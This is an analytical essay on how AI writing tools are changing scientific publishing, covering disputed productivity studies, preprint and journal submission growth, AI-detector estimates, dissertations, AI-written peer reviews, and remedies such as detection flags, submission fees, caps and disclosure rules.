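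After authors adopted AI for writing, their output was 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN. The increase was largest, 43% to 89% depending on the server, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. It was 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that the rule for dating adoption exaggerates these figures. Suppose a useless detector flags one paper in ten at random. An author has a 10% chance of a flag in a month with one paper and a 27% chance in a month with three, so the first flag tends to come in a busy month. The previous month cannot contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be quiet. When the author's output later returns to its usual level, the change looks like a rise from that quiet month.

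Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and got an average coefficient of 0.36, which corresponds to a rise of about 43%. They got 0.37 when they replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged abstracts containing ordinary words such as "data" or "paper", and 0.30 when they flagged abstracts at random.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied that the distortion is real but explains only part of the rise. Its size depends on how often the detector flags a paper, so they set a benchmark by flagging papers at random at their own detector's rate of 14.7%. Adopters' output was still about 13% above this benchmark, or 20% with a stricter definition of AI writing. In other designs that avoid the dating problem, the difference was between 7% and 25%.

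The two sides' numbers are closer than their conclusions. In tests by Renault and colleagues, randomly flagging 10% of papers gave a coefficient of 0.16, and flagging 20% gave 0.31. Flagging 14.7% should therefore give about 0.23. Subtracting that from the original 0.36 leaves 0.13, or a rise of about 14%. By this rough estimate, the dating rule produced nearly two-thirds of the measured effect.

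Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the remaining correlation, since authors choose whether and when to adopt AI. The same doubt applies to two other findings. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that Filimonovic and colleagues found 15% higher productivity among adopters in 2023 and 36% in 2024. In biomedicine, Liu and colleagues found that authors whose AI writing increased more also had a larger increase in publications.

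*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) identifies AI users by looking for citations of works that do not exist, rather than by using a text classifier. Researchers whose papers had such citations had published less than comparable researchers up to 2022, but had closed the gap by 2025. This method detects only people who do not check their references, so it reveals little about careful users.

### Difficult prose as a sign of quality

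Kusumegi and colleagues also compared the difficulty of a paper's writing with its quality. They reversed the Flesch score so that higher numbers meant more difficult text, and treated a preprint as better if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. Papers with more difficult abstracts were more likely to be published if they had no detected AI writing, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, the machine learning conference.

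AI-assisted abstracts were harder to read on all three servers, as they were at *Organization Science*. The reversal also suggests a problem with how the journal's editors analysed readability. Their regression on desk rejection assumes that readability is related to rejection in the same way for all papers. If difficult prose goes with better work in human-written papers and worse work in AI-written ones, the two relationships would partly cancel out, and readability would seem to matter less than it does.

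Kusumegi and colleagues infer that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Another explanation is that the hardest abstracts to read in the AI-assisted group are the ones AI changed most. The reversal may then reflect how much the authors relied on AI, which also made their abstracts harder to read.

### Total submissions to preprint servers

If AI makes individual authors more productive, total submissions should grow faster than before. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, tested this on arXiv's monthly submission counts without an AI detector. He separated papers listed under computer science from the rest because research on AI was expanding anyway.

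Between January 2022 and November 2025, submissions outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's long-term rate of 9%. For three years, chatbots had no visible effect on submissions in those fields. From December 2025, submissions averaged 17% above the earlier trend. The table compares year-over-year growth in the first nine months of 2025 and 2026.

| Field on arXiv | 2025 | 2026 |
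|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% |
| Economics and finance | 23% | 34% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |
| All fields except computer science | 10% | 28% |
| Computer science | 24% | 33% |

Contaldi attributes the change to AI agents, which companies began releasing in late 2025 and which can carry out long research tasks with little supervision. Both the timing and the differences between fields fit this explanation. Growth accelerated most where researchers can do all their work at a desk and least where they need experiments or observations. He gives his own paper as an example. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, work he estimates would otherwise have taken him at least a week. But his design cannot show which papers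 AI helped to produce, or whether they were good.

The long period without a break is consistent with Kusumegi and colleagues' findings. If a fifth of authors had adopted AI by 2024 and each posted 14% more papers, the total would have risen by less than 3%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

The 42% rise at *Organization Science* looks less typical by comparison. The editors' figures end before the surge of December 2025, and over the two years between their comparison periods, growth of 8.1% a year adds up to only 17%. Economics and finance on arXiv grew by about 16% a year, or 34% over two years, much closer to the journal's figure. But this section is small, with 418 papers in September 2026, and some of its growth may come from economists who used to post elsewhere.

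*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The server then limited how many papers a person can submit each month, but submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Boboris, writing for arXiv, describes a sharp increase in submissions per author. Contaldi found that this was a minor factor in the growth of mathematics papers, which rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, while higher output per author contributed 18% and smaller teams 15%. Single-author papers nearly tripled, from 1,142 to 3,049. If journals follow the same pattern, much of their extra load may come from people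 who submit one or two papers each rather than from a few prolific authors.

The content of papers also shows limited change up to 2025. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers in computer science, mathematics, physics, health and the life sciences. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish". Another 199 declined, including short, plain words such as "good" and "happen". The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. Most other trends, including the variety of vocabulary and how papers are organized, continued without a clear break.

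These word counts are consistent with the fall in readability at *Organization Science*. They are weaker evidence that little else changed, because they average over all papers. If AI had transformed one paper in ten and left the rest alone, most averages would barely have changed. The data also end in 2025, before the surge that Contaldi found.

### Working papers and journals in economics

Economics is closer to management research than physics is, and it has the best data on output. In June 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham compared the annual growth in new working papers in 2022–24 with that in 2024–26. Economists circulate working papers before publication. The NBER papers in the table come from the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose series is open only to selected researchers.

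| New papers | Annual growth, 2022–24 | Annual growth, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics on arXiv | 14% | 19% |
| Statistics on arXiv | 9% | 14% |
| Machine learning on arXiv | 18% | 18% |
| NBER | 5% | 9% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham concluded that growth had picked up, but by far less than a flood of AI papers would imply. The exception was SSRN, where the total stock of economics and finance papers grew by about 5% a year from 2020 to 2025 and has recently grown by about 10%. That means the number of new papers each year has at least doubled. But he pieced the SSRN figures together from a few archived web pages and considers them his least reliable data.

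Journal submissions rose less clearly. The *American Economic Review*, a leading journal in the field, still received fewer papers in 2025 than at its peak in 2018. Two of its sister journals, which publish applied and policy research, have grown significantly in recent years. Goldsmith-Pinkham suspects that higher fees caused part of the earlier decline. Submitting a paper cost non-members of the American Economic Association $200 in 2015 and $300 by 2020. If such fees deter authors, they will also hold back some of the papers that AI makes easier to write, so the *Review*'s numbers may understate the pressure on journals that charge less.

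By late September 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham had seen substantial growth in working papers. Journal submissions changed less, which could partly reflect a delay, since economists usually circulate a working paper before sending it to a journal.

AI writing spread much faster than output grew. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran Pangram on economics papers and found almost no AI writing in those from 2022. In 2026, nearly half of the arXiv papers and about a quarter of the NBER papers had at least one 300-word passage that Pangram classed as AI.

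That test is much looser than the one at *Organization Science*, which scored whole abstracts. A 12,000-word paper contains 40 such passages, so it counts as having AI writing even if humans wrote 97% of the text. The economics figures measure how many authors use AI somewhere in a paper, but not how many rely on it heavily.

Authors admit to much less AI use than Pangram detects. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used AI models to analyze the acknowledgments of 11,718 NBER papers issued since 2018. The share of papers acknowledging AI use rose from zero to about 5%, a fifth of the share in which Pangram found AI text. Some authors probably consider help with phrasing too minor to mention. The share thanking a human research assistant fell only from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it, so who does the work has not yet changed as much as the prose has.

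Published medical articles contain little AI text, as do those in *Organization Science*. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found it in 195 of 7,251 open-access articles (2.7%). The rate was higher for invited commentaries (6.7%) than for original research (2.2%). The sample starts in January 2022, before ChatGPT, so the recent share must be higher than the 2.7% average. These figures also exclude rejected papers, which contained most of the AI writing at *Organization Science*.

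Other editors report similar experiences. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a gloss, "but the underlying argument isn't quite there". The *Organization Science* editors likewise complained of prose that felt weightless. However, Wexler gives no figures, and an editor who starts looking for AI writing will notice more of it.

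### Conferences on AI

Submissions have grown most at AI conferences. AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors, about twice as many papers as the year before, and the organizers tripled the reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma. ICLR had 7,243 submissions for 2024, and Goldsmith-Pinkham puts the 2026 number at about 20,000.

These figures are poor evidence about the effect of AI writing, because AI research would have grown anyway. New models create new research questions, and companies and universities have hired many people to study them. Submissions were rising quickly well before coding agents existed. On arXiv, papers in the main AI category grew by 47% a year from 2022 to 2025, and Contaldi found that this growth did not speed up in 2026, when mathematics papers surged. If AI writing tools were the main cause of growth, AI papers should have surged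 as mathematics papers did, since AI researchers adopted the tools early.

Conference submissions have also grown much faster than machine learning preprints, whose growth stayed at 18% a year. Resubmission may explain part of the gap. An author who sends a rejected paper to the next conference adds a submission but no new preprint, and more rejections lead to more resubmissions.

Some authors appear to rely on AI too much. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites an account of author interviews about ten desk-rejected ICLR papers. Only one group could answer all the questions about its own work, and the others struggled or never completed an interview. Since the organizers had already rejected these papers, the interviews are weak evidence about ICLR authors in general.

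Heavy use of AI in reviews is far more common at ICLR than at *Organization Science*. In November 2025, *Nature* reported Pangram's estimate that AI had written 21% of the conference's latest reviews entirely. *Organization Science* had 188 heavily AI-written reviews in five years. Even if all had arrived in the final 12 months, they would be only about 9% of the roughly 2,000 text reviews the journal receives in a year. The real gap is probably wider, because the journal's category includes any review that scores above 70%.

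The difference may come from how conferences and journals recruit reviewers. A conference needs thousands of reviewers at once, and many will never deal with the organizers again. A senior editor at a journal picks each reviewer and may ask the same person for another report next year. AI researchers are also more used to chatbots than management scholars are.

### Dissertations

Doctoral students have little reason to use AI to produce more dissertations, since each needs only one. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) covers about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2019 and May 2026. The sample includes nearly all graduates in the sciences and 85% of those in engineering. The researchers scored every dissertation abstract with Pangram. They also checked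 a random sample of full texts and confirmed that AI writing in the abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest of the dissertation.

A study of dissertations found no AI writing in those filed before 2023, but found it in 29% of those filed in 2026. Students from non-English-speaking countries and students at lower-ranked programmes used it more. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

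AI writing can therefore spread quickly even where it cannot add to the number of texts. Students may use AI to finish their dissertations sooner or to write better English. Authors who submit to *Organization Science* have the same motives, so much of the AI writing there could be in papers they would have submitted anyway. The parallel is not exact, because many STEM dissertations consist largely of articles, and a student who saves time on one chapter can use it to write another paper.

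Gross and colleagues worry that students who delegate their writing to AI learn less. Among graduates of the same programme and year, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to start academic research careers and more likely to go into industry. AI use may have weakened their training, or students who had already decided to leave academia may have put less effort into their dissertations. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

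### Shared reliance on Pangram

Pangram's software produced the estimates of AI writing for *Organization Science*, for economics, for ICLR reviews and for dissertations. A flaw in the detector could distort all four in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate methods would be. The studies have other links too. Gross and colleagues received credits from Pangram, as the *Organization Science* editors did, and they cite the editors' work to support using abstracts. Two of the three dissertation researchers work at Duke, as Hasan does.

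False positives are unlikely to explain the rise. Pangram found almost no AI writing in economics papers from 2022 or dissertations from before 2023, and each result is a separate test on human texts from that field. Pangram could still be less accurate on texts written since then, because AI models have changed and people's own writing may have changed too.

Researchers could check this with authors who say how they used AI. Wallsten's NBER papers would suit this, because some of the disclosures mention drafting. A small result from medicine suggests the check would be worthwhile. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* included 15 articles whose authors disclosed using AI in the writing, and its detector classed only six as more than 10% AI-generated. Either AI contributed little to the other nine or the detector missed it.

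Studies using different methods agree on some findings. Kusumegi and colleagues and Bekkerman and colleagues detected the change in writing from word frequencies, which cannot confirm Pangram's percentages. In management, biomedicine, STEM dissertations and preprints, authors who probably learned English as a second language use AI more or increase their output more with it. AI-assisted abstracts on all three preprint servers are also harder to read.

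Pangram's errors cannot explain why the results on submission growth conflict, because counting papers requires no detector. Before December 2025, arXiv submissions outside computer science grew at their usual rate, and submissions to the *American Economic Review* had not regained their 2018 level. Over the same period, submissions to *Organization Science* grew much faster than their past trend. This makes it more plausible that a local cause, such as the faster decisions Pierce introduced, explains part of the 42% rise. The surge in preprints since then suggests that more journals will see rapid growth as those papers reach them, including some that grew little in the first three years after ChatGPT's release.

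## Remedies proposed and tried

*Organization Science* has so far coped with the extra submissions mainly by recruiting editors, but it cannot keep doubling its team. Gartenberg and colleagues discuss AI detection, submission fees and changes in how universities judge researchers. They present their ideas for journals as possibilities rather than recommendations. Other journals and conferences have already tried some of these ideas, along with submission caps and rules on disclosing AI use.

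### Detection as a flag for editors

Gartenberg and colleagues would let editors see a paper's AI score so they can look more closely at some papers before asking reviewers to spend time on them. They oppose automatic desk rejection based on the score. They call it "premature" and expect authors to game it. They are also uncomfortable deciding how much AI use is acceptable.

Their published figures show roughly what an automatic rule would do. The table assumes 1,000 submissions with the same mix of AI scores and editors' decisions as the journal's submissions since ChatGPT's release. It also assumes that authors wrote 600 of the abstracts without AI, and that the detector makes mistakes on these at the same rate as before ChatGPT, when about 5.4% of abstracts scored 15% or higher and 0.5% scored above 30%. All numbers are rounded.

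| Automatic rule | Papers rejected | Editors would have desk-rejected | Editors would have sent to reviewers | Would have earned an invitation to revise | Human-written abstracts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject above 70% | 100 | 70 | 31 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Reject above 30% | 252 | 156 | 96 | 12 | 3 |
| Reject at 15% or higher | 416 | 220 | 196 | 33 | 32 |

With the cutoff at 30%, editors would have a quarter fewer papers to read, and only three of the 252 rejected papers would have human-written abstracts. But the rule would also reject 96 papers that editors would have sent to reviewers, including 12 that would have received an invitation to revise. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, which comes from treating AI writing as proof that a paper is weak. The detector would already be right about the AI writing in nearly all of these papers.

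The rule would also work less well once authors knew about it. An author could write a 250-word abstract by hand, or reword an AI draft until Pangram gives it a low score. The rule would then mostly catch people who had not heard of it or who saw no reason to hide a chatbot's help with their English.

A flag avoids these automatic rejections, but it saves less work because an editor still has to read the paper. It also adds only a little information about how reviewers will judge a paper, since outcomes for high- and low-scoring papers differed much less after review than at the desk. Editors who see a high score may also read the paper less charitably. The journal could measure this effect by showing editors the scores for a random half of submissions and comparing their decisions on the two halves.

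Some venues use detectors more strictly than the editors recommend. The AI conference IJCAI lets authors polish their style and language with a chatbot, but it runs detectors and desk-rejects papers it finds to be AI-written. Karr and colleagues' test of AI-improved abstracts showed that detectors cannot reliably distinguish AI-polished text from AI-written text.

The preprint server arXiv is more cautious. According to CERN Courier, it uses an algorithm to find suspect papers but bans authors only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that do not exist or a chatbot's comments left in the text. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that the ban lasts a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them. This standard of evidence protects authors from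 false accusations but catches only those who do not check their text.

Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, suggests that journals run every paper through Pangram, at least for now, and decide for themselves what to do with the scores. He also proposes that editors desk-reject papers with bad prose, which they can do without using a detector or mentioning AI. Munger, who edits a journal, estimates that finding reviewers, collecting their reports and reaching a decision takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. His colleague Drew Dimmery prefers rejecting papers for bad prose because he worries that journals would keep using a detector long after it had stopped working well.

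Rejecting papers for their prose could hurt researchers who write in a second language, and editors at *Organization Science* already desk-reject papers from non-native-English teams far more often than others. Editors would also have to tell bad writing from unfamiliar writing in the short time they have for each paper.

Reviewers can also sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, which commits them to declining papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, on the grounds that they can't assume the authors chose the claims and would defend them. The statement acknowledges that AI writing is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and that long-term solutions should not depend heavily on detection. If many reviewers sign, editors will have to invite more reviewers for each such paper or reject more of these papers before review.

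### Submission fees

Submitting a paper takes little effort, but editors and reviewers must spend time assessing it. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review, so that people who submit at a normal rate pay little or nothing.

A fee should deter weak papers more than strong ones. In the earlier example, AI reduced the cost of writing a weak paper to $2,000, and its 2% chance of acceptance was worth $2,320 to the author. A $400 fee would raise the cost above that value. A paper with a 20% chance would be worth $23,200, so the same fee would hardly matter. But a $100 fee would not deter even the weak paper, and no fee will deter authors whose universities pay it for them.

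A fee high enough to influence a professor at a rich business school could exclude a researcher at a poor one. Gartenberg and colleagues say that any fee would have to take authors' resources into account, and they do not want to tax people who produce a lot of good work. Thiel fears that both fees and detection would preserve the cultural barriers that already keep some scholars out.

IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a $100 fee for each submission to the 2026 conference, waived if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. The organizers promised to spend all the proceeds on supporting reviewers and to assess the policy's effects. If a professor co-writes one paper with each of three students, all three papers incur the fee, even though each student has submitted only one.

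A fee that rises with each paper an author submits may also miss much of the growth in submissions. Even if papers at *Organization Science* had three authors on average, the average author submitted fewer than two in the five years of the study. Editors cannot see what authors have under review elsewhere, so someone with one paper at each of ten journals would pay the lowest rate at all ten unless the journals shared their records.

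### Annual caps

In their essay, the editors of Organization Science also list an annual limit on submissions as an option. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) adopted one on 1 July 2026. According to JPART (2026), the journal received 45 to 50 submissions a month when its current editors took over in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. JPART's editors attribute the rise largely to generative AI.

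Under the new rule, authors can submit at most three papers in a calendar year and must stop once editors desk-reject two. For 2026 only, the limits are four submissions and three desk rejections. The desk-rejection limit makes the rule better targeted than a simple cap on submissions, because it stops authors early only if their papers repeatedly fail to reach reviewers. It also gives authors a reason to check a paper before submitting it.

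A paper counts towards the cap of every listed author. If a professor has had two desk rejections in a year, a doctoral student can't submit a joint paper with that professor until the next year, even if it would be the student's first submission. JPART acknowledges that the cap has drawbacks and will review the policy in June 2027.

The machine learning conference ICLR introduced two limits for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors may submit only one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer. The organizers published some of the data behind these rules, which show that about 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author among the reviewers. Editors desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer.

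These figures suggest that neither limit would have reduced submissions much in 2026. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or about 8% of all submissions, came from authors with several such papers, and the new rule would still have let each of them submit one. The organizers expected the share of papers without a reviewer to be much higher in 2027, so the limit on those papers may matter more then.

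ICLR also acknowledges that the rule could hurt established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. The rule gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer as an author in name only, and the organizers have asked people to report such arrangements.

arXiv's experience suggests that submission caps have a limited effect on this kind of growth. Submissions rose to a record even after arXiv introduced a monthly cap, although they might have risen further without one. In mathematics, most of the growth came from additional authors, which a per-person cap does little to limit.

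### Disclosure rules

Many journals ask authors to state how they used AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham looked up the rules of the top 50 economics journals in the RePEc ranking. Of these, 34 were covered only by their publisher's policy, 12 had their own guidance, and four had no public requirement that he could find. Authors can easily miss a publisher's rule. Wiley requires disclosure, for example, but *Econometrica*, which it publishes, does not mention this when authors submit.

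The journals' own rules also differ. The American Economic Association asks authors to describe any use of AI in drafting or editing text, while the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting. An author who had a chatbot correct the grammar would have to tell the association but not the *Journal of Labor Economics*. The medical journal *JAMA* asks for the software's name, version and maker, and the dates of use.

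Goldsmith-Pinkham asks what decision a disclosure is supposed to help someone make. Version numbers and dates might help a reader repeat an analysis, but they are little use to an editor who wants to know whether the authors understand their own argument. He does not oppose disclosure, but thinks journals should explain its purpose.

The Academy of Management, a scholarly association, asks authors to report AI use separately for five stages of research, from developing the idea to editing the text. Authors must also confirm that they checked and accepted anything AI produced. OBHDP's *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing* describes a disclosure form that the journal publishes if it accepts the paper. Only editors see the form during review, which keeps reviewers from marking a paper down for disclosing AI use. If AI was an important part of the method, for example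 if it coded interviews, authors must also describe that use in the manuscript, where reviewers can assess it.

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure of AI use, and that researchers in the field should treat it as part of the research instead of a chore. He begins the essay with his own disclosure, which names the model he used, lists its tasks, including finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that he wrote all the text himself. Readers then know which parts to check.

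Disclosure rules depend on authors telling the truth. In *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?*, Taylor (2026) found that 82.2% of the sociologists surveyed supported mandatory disclosure statements, but only 22% trusted them. They also disagreed about what authors should have to disclose. For example, 40% thought it unacceptable to have AI outline an article, while 34% thought it acceptable without disclosure.

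Enforcement appears to be weak as well. Within two months in late 2026, Munger received three requests to review papers that he considered largely or substantially AI-written. All three journals required disclosure, but the authors had disclosed nothing or left out part of their AI use. He wrote to the editors each time, and they declined to act. Some told him that their publisher did not allow them to enforce the rule formally. Munger identified the AI writing by reading, and three cases from one reviewer cannot show how common this is. But they fit the evidence that few authors admit to the AI use that detectors find in economics working papers or dissertations.

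A disclosure rule that editors don't enforce puts honest authors at a disadvantage, because their papers may be judged more harshly if they admit to using AI, and they would risk little by hiding it. To enforce the rule, editors would again need proof of how AI was used, and a detector cannot show who had the ideas or ran the analysis.

Gartenberg and colleagues do not list author disclosure among their ways of managing submission volume. Their essay quotes a reader who calls generic disclosure boxes "theater" and wants detailed examples of good AI use instead. A disclosure statement takes a few minutes to write, so it is unlikely to reduce submissions much, but it could help editors and readers judge the papers.

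### AI assistance for editors and reviewers

Thiel would rather add AI to the review process than try to limit authors' use of it. She proposes that each journal train an AI "co-editor" on its published articles and its editors' priorities. The co-editor would tell authors precisely where a paper fell short, and authors could question it about its comments up to some limit. Thiel hopes it could recognize a new and sound contribution even if the authors organized their argument in an unfamiliar way.

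Thiel also suggests that authors first register a planned paper or discuss it with the AI co-editor. Human editors would use the result to decide whether to invite a full submission. She says *Management and Organization Review* already has editors approve papers before full submission, but without the AI. Human reviewers could also consult the co-editor about literature and theory, leaving them more time for the methods and for problems that AI cannot detect.

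Training the co-editor on published articles could defeat one of Thiel's main aims. If a journal has favored Anglo-American ways of arguing, as she believes, its published articles will reflect that preference and the co-editor will learn it. If *Organization Science* tested the co-editor on old submissions, agreement with past decisions would not prove it fair, because it might only have learned to reject the kinds of papers that editors had rejected before. A better test would be to have specialists judge the ideas in a sample of papers, including some that the journal had rejected, and compare their judgments with the co-editor's.

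The invitation model might bring a journal many more submissions, because a proposal is quicker to write than a paper, especially with AI. Editors would save time only if they could assess proposals much faster than papers and reliably predict from them which papers would succeed. That prediction depends on judging novelty and importance, and experiments suggest that AI reviewers are weakest at this.

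*Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, proposes a workflow with an AI model as a structured, trained first reviewer. The *Organization Science* editors imagine a similar role for AI in their essay. They write that tools such as refine.ink already help authors find problems before they submit, and that such tools might one day handle a paper's core technical and design issues so that reviewers can focus on questions that need human judgment.

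Confidentiality is an obstacle to using AI in peer review. The *Generative AI Guidelines* of *Operations Research*, another INFORMS journal, forbid reviewers to upload confidential manuscripts to public AI tools but allow them to upload papers that are already openly available online. Tang, INFORMS's vice-president of publications, circulated a stricter policy, which the *INFORMS Journal on Computing* adopted in August 2023. It says reviewers should not use generative AI to assist with reviews at all. A private system run by the journal would address confidentiality concerns. Thiel also suggests asking authors for consent, and she expects most to agree because they use AI themselves.

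### Changing what universities reward

Detection, fees and caps don't change researchers' incentive to publish as much as they can. In the WashU interview, Pierce says universities should stop counting publications and judge scholars on their best few contributions. Gartenberg and colleagues want promotion committees to read candidates' papers and hiring departments to stop treating publication counts as the main sign of quality. At a minimum, they ask schools to disclose publication bonuses and rewards tied to journal lists.

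If a committee considers only a candidate's three best papers, the candidate has less reason to write a fourth of similar quality. But if "best" means "published in a leading journal", candidates still need three acceptances. *Organization Science* accepted about 8% of submissions in mid-2024, or one in every 12 or 13, so a researcher without three such articles would have as much reason as before to submit often. The change would reduce submissions more if committees gave credit for a good working paper.

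Reading candidates' papers takes far longer than counting them and leaves more room for favoritism. Pierce notes that many public universities count publications to guard against biased evaluations. Gartenberg and colleagues add that schools worry about the legal risks of relying on subjective judgments. A candidate denied tenure can check a count but may find it hard to challenge a committee's opinion of a paper.

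A school that changes its rules alone may also drop in the rankings. The editors' comparison of schools doesn't show how much submissions would fall if many schools stopped counting papers at the same time.

### What Organization Science has done since April 2026

The journal's most direct response has been a special issue, "AI-Enabled Frontiers in Organizational Science", which Gartenberg, Hasan and Pierce are editing with five other researchers. In the journal's *Calls for Papers*, the editors invite new kinds of research that AI makes possible, such as new forms of measurement and simulated social systems, as well as critical work on AI's limits. They do not want conventional full-length papers about AI, or "AI slop".

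Authors had from 1 October to 1 November 2026 to submit a research proposal and a prototype. Joint development follows, including an in-person workshop, and the results will appear as short articles and letters. As in Thiel's invitation model, editors see the idea before anyone writes a full paper, but there is no AI co-editor. The process also follows the editors' own advice that journals should signal their interest in ambitious work, even if it is messier than usual. It does not directly reduce the number of ordinary submissions.

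Murray is a guest editor of another special issue, "Agency in the Age of AI", with submissions due on 1 February 2027. The issue is about how AI changes ideas about who acts and who is responsible in organizations, so it treats AI more as a research subject than as a problem for journals. The journal plans to review these papers faster than usual because the technology is changing quickly.

On 26 October 2026 the journal published another editorial on AI, *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI* (Murray, 2026). It is about research that relies on material such as interviews and observation, and it covers "considerations, critiques, and craft", according to its subtitle.

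In June 2026, two months after the study, Organization Science's submission guidelines still had no submission fee, annual cap or specific rule on AI use by authors or reviewers. The journal is covered by its publisher's general policy, INFORMS's *Publication Ethics*, which allows authors to use generative AI in preparing manuscripts but not to list it as an author.

Pierce told WashU that fixed policies on AI will soon be out of date, and that journals should design a new way of evaluating research instead of adjusting the current one. That will take a large collective effort, and in the meantime the journal's editors have to decide what to do with more than 100 new papers a month.
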